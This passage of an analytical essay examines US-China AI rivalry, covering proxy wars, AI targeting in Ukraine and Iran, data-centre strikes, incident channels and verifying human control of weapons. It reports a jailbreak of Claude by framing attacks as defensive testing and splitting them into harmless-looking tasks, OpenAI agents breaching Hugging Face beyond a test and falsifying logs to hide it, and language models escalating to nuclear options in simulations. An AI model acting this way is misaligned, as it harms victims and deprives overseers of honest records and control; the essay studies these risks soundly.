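Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance of success. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. These probabilities are one researcher's judgments. If each were ten percentage points lower, the chance of success would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, 39%. The steps also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

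## What do proxy conflicts do to the competition?

A government that won't risk a world war to stop a rival's AI project can still work against that rival elsewhere. In a proxy conflict, rival powers act through third parties that they arm, supply or direct. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they took opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. A patron usually spends less on such a war than on a direct one and can often deny its part in it. But it may struggle to control the proxy, which has its own aims.

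### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may encourage these smaller wars. According to the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965, two states that can destroy each other will both avoid a major war. Each also expects the other to keep a small war small, so small wars seem safer to start. Robert Rauchhaus's statistical study *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a major war but had more low-level conflicts.

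The paradox depends on both sides trusting that the violence will stay limited. A government that thought any skirmish could turn nuclear would avoid skirmishes too. If AI made small wars harder to contain, each one would be more dangerous, but governments that recognised this might start fewer of them.

The United States and China might fight each other directly rather than through proxies. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) judge that a limited war in the seas of East Asia, which could escalate to some use of nuclear weapons, is more likely than a land war in Europe was during the Cold War. The reasons they give in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* include Asia's geography and the strategic value of Taiwan.

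### How smaller wars could make AI more dangerous

Research on AI and war has mostly been about wars between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues for more attention to smaller wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state.

War speeds up the adoption of AI, because an army under attack can't wait for years of testing. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war in Ukraine cut development cycles from years to months. Combat also provides experience that no test range can reproduce, and developers can use footage of real targets to improve the software that recognises them.

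Military systems then spread to other countries. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Lessons from the use of Iranian drones in Ukraine have gone into systems that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels also rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and some cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion for training. But the attacks increased before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has so far spread from war zones to criminal groups.

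AI could also shorten the time people have to make decisions. If one side's software picks targets in seconds, the other side can't safely deliberate for an hour. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for AI-assisted command includes integrating nuclear command and communications, although this doesn't mean that AI would decide when to use nuclear weapons. They also describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. These were older models in an invented world, so the results are weak evidence of how a real military system would behave, but they are a reason to keep people in charge.

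Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether war could lead armies to deploy AI systems they can't control. They call this their most speculative route. It depends on safer systems being slower or less capable, and even then commanders may prefer reliable weapons.

### From a proxy war to a great-power war

To examine direct escalation, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four factors:

*W* = *N* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

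where

- *W* is the expected number of great-power wars
- *N* is the number of smaller wars that could draw in great powers
- *I* is the share in which great powers join opposing sides
- *E* is the share of those that escalate towards a direct confrontation
- *D* is the share of those escalations that the powers defuse.

They don't put numbers into the formula, but an example shows that the success rate of crisis management matters most. Suppose a decade has 10 such wars, great powers take opposing sides in half of them, 40% of those escalate, and the powers defuse 98% of the escalations. Then *W* is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.04. If great powers took opposing sides in 60% of the wars, *W* would rise only to 0.048. But if fake videos and faster weapons reduced the success rate of crisis management from 98% to 95%, *W* would rise to 0.10.

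None of the dozens of proxy conflicts in the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to good crisis management rather than low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, reliable ways to talk to each other, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines and some distance from their proxies. They had many potential crises to manage, since American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

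The Cold War record also doesn't rule out a moderate risk of escalation. If each of 40 proxy wars had an independent 2% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would be a 45% chance that none did. But the record is equally consistent with a much smaller risk.

### Reasons to expect a modest effect

Proxies can help great powers avoid fighting each other directly. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 without a direct clash with NATO, and the danger of one rose when Russia sent in its own army on a large scale. AI-enabled proxies might make involvement cheaper and easier to deny, which could increase the number of such wars while making each less likely to escalate.

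Cheap drones may also favour defence. In Ukraine, drones and sensors have led to very heavy losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles. By Jervis's reasoning, a defensive advantage should ease the security dilemma. However, Kempkey and colleagues cite a RAND assessment that large numbers of cheap, capable drones could become more cost-effective. States might then race to outproduce each other even if the drones favoured defence.

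Kempkey and colleagues also quote doubts that military AI is an arms race, because spending on it is growing much more slowly than spending did in past arms races. Much of the spending on military AI might have happened even if no smaller war had demonstrated its use.

They are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, and say any increase in that risk may be modest. Their ratings, such as "likely", express how confident they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise.

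### What AI did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a proxy conflict on only one side, because Western states arm Ukraine while Russia fights with its own army. Both sides use AI mainly to recognise targets. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that help them identify a target in the last part of their flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

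The computers in the Lancet are evidence that Russia has the hardware for this, but they don't show how often the software picks the right target. The Avengers figure comes from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in 2024, who had reason to impress allies and donors. It counts what the software flagged, so it could include errors and repeat sightings of the same vehicle. According to Kempkey and colleagues, neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms by August 2026.

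### What AI did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war gave China and Russia a chance to watch American military AI in use without fighting the United States themselves. It wasn't strictly a proxy war, because the United States fought Iran directly.

The US military used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the American company Palantir, in its Iran campaign. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, publicly confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The most detailed account of what the tools did comes from unnamed sources in the Washington Post (relayed in News, 2026, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*). The sources said that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates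 and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

Hours before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration banned Claude from government systems, with six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

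In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Maven also used xAI's Grok and that Maven had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He praised the efficiency that Grok made possible. His statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but he made it in an environmental lawsuit, to help xAI keep its gas turbines running. It also doesn't show how much Grok contributed during those first 96 hours, when the military was still using Claude.

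| System | Supplier | What it reportedly did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Palantir | Organised intelligence and targeting in Iran | Sworn Pentagon statement |
| Claude | Anthropic | Suggested and ranked targets in Iran | Government confirmed its use; details come from unnamed sources |
| Grok | xAI | Worked within Maven | Sworn Pentagon statement; role in the first days unclear |
| Avengers | Ukrainian government | Flagged 12,000 targets a week | Ukrainian official |
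| Lancet | Russian maker, with Nvidia computers | Recognised targets in final approach | Parts identified by a research institute; accuracy unknown |

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that AI cut the planning of complex strikes from days or weeks to minutes or seconds, which academics call "decision compression". The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single commander approving all of them in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. But 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have spent about an hour on each, and the military could have checked many targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them.

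One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so AI's role remains unconfirmed. People also make such mistakes without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

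Speed also didn't produce a quick victory. US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month, and by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

### Data centres as targets

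On 1 March, drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Amazon confirmed the damage but did not say whose drones caused it, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. An Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government work is held only in the United States, though contractors' data might have been affected. The Guards also had reason to present the attack as a deliberate blow to the US military, especially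 as the drone in Bahrain landed near the building rather than on it.

Amazon designs its cloud so that other sites can take over if one fails, but Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in its Emirati region at once. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. The sites' guards, fences and cameras could keep out intruders but not drones, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Hindustan Times reported in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) that the damaged data centres were still offline in September. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

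The attacks show that even a much weaker state can disable large data centres for months, which is relevant to proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage. But the targets were commercial cloud sites close to Iran, not known AI training sites inside a nuclear-armed state, and losing them did not stop the American campaign.

Data centres may become more attractive targets as armed forces rely on them more. Stanley argued that a court should protect xAI's power supply, claiming that building data centres at massive scale is "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production" (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). An enemy could use the same comparison to justify bombing that power supply.

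### Cyber operations and deniability

States can also compete through hackers who work for the government, a contractor or a criminal group with official protection. The victim has to work out who was responsible, which is called attribution. Investigators compare the attackers' tools, servers, working hours and targets with those of known groups. But attackers can rent servers abroad and copy another group's methods. Even if investigators identify the hackers, a government can deny having sent them.

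*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to carry out the attacks. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

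The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords and data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

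Anthropic had evidence that an ordinary investigator would lack, because the attackers' instructions passed through its own service. But it didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check who was responsible. Its estimate of AI's share of the work may be too high if the operators did work it couldn't see. The company had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that it could catch misuse, though admitting that hackers had fooled the model was embarrassing. The report is good evidence that someone used Claude in a serious espionage campaign, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government ordered it.

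If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own chips, no company would see their instructions, and investigators would have only the traces left in the victims' networks. AI could make those traces less informative too, because a system that works around the clock doesn't reveal its operators' time zone, and many groups could use the same model.

An AI system might attack someone without orders. Kempkey and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. If a similar intrusion reached a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might not believe it was an accident.

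### Do these conflicts make rivals easier to judge?

War reveals some of how a state uses AI, which is otherwise hard to see. Before 2026, a Chinese analyst could only suspect that American forces would use commercial chatbots to help choose targets. The Pentagon has since confirmed it in court. The war also showed that a single platform could use models from more than one company.

If the Pentagon can replace one company's model with another's, China has reason to treat every leading American model as a possible military system. The United States could draw the same conclusion about Chinese models. That would make it harder to reach an agreement separating military AI from civilian AI.

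War reveals much less about how capable a rival's AI is. Outsiders can count strikes, but the number also depends on aircraft, missiles and years of intelligence work. The people who know what the software contributed often have reasons to exaggerate it, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles in the 1950s. A weapon that works against Iran might fail against a stronger opponent that can jam its signals or deceive its sensors. Unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never appear on a battlefield.

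Chinese leaders could draw opposite conclusions from the Iran war. Some might decide that China must catch up quickly because an AI-assisted attack killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, while others might conclude that AI was not decisive because Iran was still fighting nine months later. Fear of falling behind seems likely to influence military planning more, because underestimating a rival could be disastrous, while overestimating one mainly wastes money. To judge how much AI mattered, Chinese analysts would need to know how many of the first 1,000 targets were on American and Israeli lists before the software ranked them.

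## What can rivals agree on when compliance cannot be checked?

A state that expects to gain a decisive lead over its rivals has reason to reassure them, because a rival that expects the worst may attack first. The state's past wars against weaker enemies are little evidence of what it would do with such a lead over a strong one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals, in many cases without admitting foreign inspectors. The danger of a preventive attack arises as soon as a rival thinks AI might give one country a decisive lead, so the paper's argument doesn't assume that it ever will.

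### Why an aggressive state would copy most signals

Patell and Guest adapt a game that political scientists use to study threats. One state is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. It is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by threatening its rival's survival, or aggressive, in which case it gains a lot. Only the leading state knows which it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state sends a signal, which may be costly.
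2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains its lead and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose a war costs each side 20, and the rival loses 100 if the leading state exploits its lead. The rival is better off attacking if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%.

The leading state could try to prove its good intentions by spending money it will never get back. A restrained state would pay up to 20 for peace, because a war would cost it that much. An aggressive state would pay up to 80, because peace saves it the 20 and also lets it collect 60. Any amount high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the spending can't show which kind of state the leader is.

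Collateral works better, because the state loses it only if it exploits its lead.

| Signal | Restrained state | Aggressive state | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent regardless of later behaviour | Pays up to 20 | Pays up to 80 | Nothing |
| Collateral below 60 | Offers it | Offers it, then exploits its lead | Nothing |
| Collateral of 60 or more | Offers it | Offers it and holds back | Nothing about intentions, but it has no need to attack |
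| Collateral of 80 or more, if an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its lead unused | Offers it | Refuses | Which kind of state it faces |

Only the last signal is informative, because an aggressive state won't copy it. This holds only for an unusual kind of aggressor that would accept a war now because it fears being overtaken later if it doesn't use its lead. In the third row, the rival never learns which kind of state it is dealing with, but the collateral restrains both kinds.

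Intentions can also change. A restrained government may lose an election, or find that it likes dominance once it has the chance. In the game, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of such a change above 20%, even if the original promise was sincere. This applies only when the collateral is too small to restrain an aggressive successor, but collateral of 60 would not restrain a successor who valued the prize at 200.

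Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is also unsure whether a decisive lead is possible and whether the other state will get one. Suppose the rival puts each of those chances at 60%, along with the chance that the other state would exploit its lead. The combined chance is about 22%, just enough to justify an attack. If some reassurance lowers the chance of exploitation to 50%, the combined chance falls to 18% and the rival waits. But if the rival valued the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, it would attack at any combined chance above 2%.

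### Chips held abroad as collateral

The United States could offer collateral by placing many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Its rival could see the chips there without inspecting anything on American soil. Plan A would have both rivals do something similar.

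At 2025 prices, a million H100-equivalents held abroad as collateral would be worth about $31 billion, which is a lot to leave in foreign hands but very little compared with dominance over every other country. Collateral worth $1 trillion would take 32 million H100-equivalents, more than companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Losing the chips would harm the United States more than their price suggests, because it would also lose the use of them. The extra harm would depend on how many chips it had at home, which the rival could only estimate.

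Using chips as collateral raises other difficulties. If the owner gets them back on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then, which is why Patell and Guest like the idea of an asset that its owner can use while it stays abroad. Powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, so the collateral might have to grow with the economy. A state strong enough to crush its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to any of this today.

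### Cheaper signals

A president could publicly promise never to use AI against another country's sovereignty. Breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for deceiving an adversary if the country gained by it. A state with a decisive lead would also care less about what other governments thought.

Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. The law would be public and would bind later presidents until Congress repealed it. It would need careful wording, though. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

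Patell and Guest also suggest tighter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, though this could backfire by implying that new AI weapons are on the way. They propose asking developers to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This is a weak guarantee, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it.

Patell and Guest argue that such measures would benefit the United States too, because it would be less likely to have to fight a very damaging war. This is their reply to critics who see the measures as concessions to an adversary. They analyze only American restraint and leave open how China might offer the same.

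### What the United States and China have agreed

The promises the two governments have actually made require them to give up much less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither side can check whether the other complies, but each has its own reasons to do so. A leader who let a machine decide on a nuclear strike would lose control over the country's survival and gain little except speed.

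President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for dialogue. American and Chinese specialists differed in tone about the visit. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, describes the channels' "uncertain promise", while an assessment from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

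In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official, had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue through which each side can notify the other of threats, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

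Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), differ a good deal from the Chinese account in Global Times.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
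| Source | Bessent, in an interview | Report of Xi's remarks, based on the state news agency Xinhua |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | Artificial intelligence |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI doesn't act alone in major military actions | AI always remains under human control |
| Limits on military use | Yes | None mentioned |
| Status | The presidents agreed it | The two countries should work towards it |

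The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may have promised something in private that Chinese officials chose not to publish, or Bessent may have read a military commitment into a general remark about human control. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), which doesn't help decide between these explanations.

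The two sides even use different terms. After the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese account of the November meeting still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

### What an incident channel needs

Confidence-building measures, such as the incident channel, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. The two sides can therefore use the channel without verifying any limit, but they need to know when an incident has happened.

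The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for an attack by AI agents. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents involved tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators could have spent a week studying an American attack, partly from false records, while nobody in Washington knew about it.

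Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has taken a partial step toward this. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies would also announce controls to stop models from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly. These controls address the kind of incident that a reporting system would need to cover, but the published commitments don't require companies to report one to the government.

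The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would catch more near misses, but the rival would also learn something from each notice about what the sender's models can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

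Finally, each side needs people who can receive a warning and understand it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that any warning involving nuclear command systems quickly reach both countries' leaders. Each government would therefore have to name contacts the other could reach at any hour.

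A government warned that another state's AI has broken into its network by accident usually can't check whether the intrusion was accidental, and a state caught spying could always make the same claim. A warning is more convincing if it comes before the victim notices the intrusion, because the sender gives up its access to the victim's network. A state that was spying would want to keep that access, so it is less likely to send an early warning.

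Suppose China thinks that an intrusion by an American AI agent is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. It expects the United States to give early warning of 80% of accidents, and to give the same warning for 20% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. After an early warning, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50% to 80%. If China discovers the intrusion without a warning, the chance falls to 20%. An apology after discovery changes little, because the United States would probably offer one whether the intrusion was accidental or deliberate.

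A channel without domestic reporting could therefore do harm. In the July case, the American government could not have warned anyone in time, and China might have taken its silence as a sign of guilt.

### Why human control of a weapon is hard to verify

In a drone that waits for an operator's approval before each strike, the approval step may be only a small part of the software. The drone's owner could remove that step after an inspection, or keep a second version of the software for wartime, without changing how the drone looks or flies. An inspector who studied the software closely enough to be sure would also learn how the drone finds its targets and how to fool it. This is another case of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where telling a permitted system from a forbidden one takes more access than a state can safely give.

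A state that watches a rival's drone in combat cannot tell whether an officer approved a strike, because approved and unapproved strikes look the same from outside. The rival could share its log of approvals, but it writes that log itself and could falsify it.

A human can also be formally involved in a decision without exercising any judgment, as when an officer approves every suggested target within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make themselves, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

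In one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in any military decision, AI should not act alone in major military actions, and no major operation should begin without a human. The first would cover every drone strike, while the last would let machines do the fighting once a president had ordered a war. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each attack. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how it would apply or monitor the understanding. They also still have to decide what counts as a major action.

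Both countries probably comply already with the narrowest reading of the promise, so each learns almost nothing about the other from it. The broadest reading would interfere with both countries' plans, because requiring a human to approve each decision would slow their armed forces down. Liao says China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

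### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Hours after Bessent's interview, a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

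Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, attributes the failure of the final all-night session to Russian objections. Both accounts can be true, since Russia may have objected most strongly to rules that the United States and Israel also opposed.

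The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both have a point, because the members have agreed to draft something after more than ten years of discussion, but any of them can still block it in 2028.

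The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It points out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. Those states could write a treaty on their own, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. Even a treaty that every state signed would need a way to check compliance, or it might fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

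The American position in Geneva is in tension with Bessent's claim that both presidents want humans involved in military decisions, possibly because each government can interpret a spoken understanding as it likes, while other states can hold a government to the text of a treaty.

### Who wants to slow down?

None of these understandings would slow AI development. In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for controlling its pace. That November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, demanded a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are, and wants researchers to leave the "default path".

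The Trump administration accepts some safety measures but not slower development. Trump has said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier. On that view, a pause would weaken American security even if China paused too, because existing Chinese models would remain in use.

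China's public position is about controlling AI rather than slowing its development. In the published Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi didn't propose that either country slow down. His government objects to American chip controls, which are meant to slow only China.

Others doubt that any substantial deal is possible. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow, according to VOA. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. Trachtenberg's argument about rivals with opposed aims supports the same conclusion.

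The sceptics have a good case against an unverified pause. In Gan's example, both countries advance unless they monitor each other. The sceptics' case is much weaker against an incident channel, which doesn't require either side to give up any capability. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### What a promise can do without checks

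An unverified promise is most likely to hold when neither side would gain much by breaking it. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons seems to fit this description. So does a promise to answer the other side's warnings, and each side would also notice at once if the other stopped answering. Both governments said New START's limits held after its inspections stopped, though satellites could still watch the missiles. Nothing comparable would show whether an officer had approved a drone strike, or whether a known data centre was running a forbidden experiment.

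Promises can also help states that already want restraint but doubt each other. In the assurance game described earlier, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A promise that takes no sacrifice to make could raise a government's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 70%, if it found the promise at all believable. But the same promise would not lead a government in a prisoner's dilemma to hold back.

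A spoken understanding can become more credible if a government writes it into domestic law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, American courts, journalists and members of Congress could look for violations that Chinese inspectors would never see, and China could read much of what they found. The United States would learn far less from a similar Chinese law, because China has no free press or independent legislature to look for violations.

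A government that believes an unverified promise might stop looking for violations or put off its own defences. That risk is small for the November understanding because the two sides have said too little about it for either to plan around it safely. They could make it more useful, while revealing few secrets, by writing down which military actions count as major and who must approve them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.
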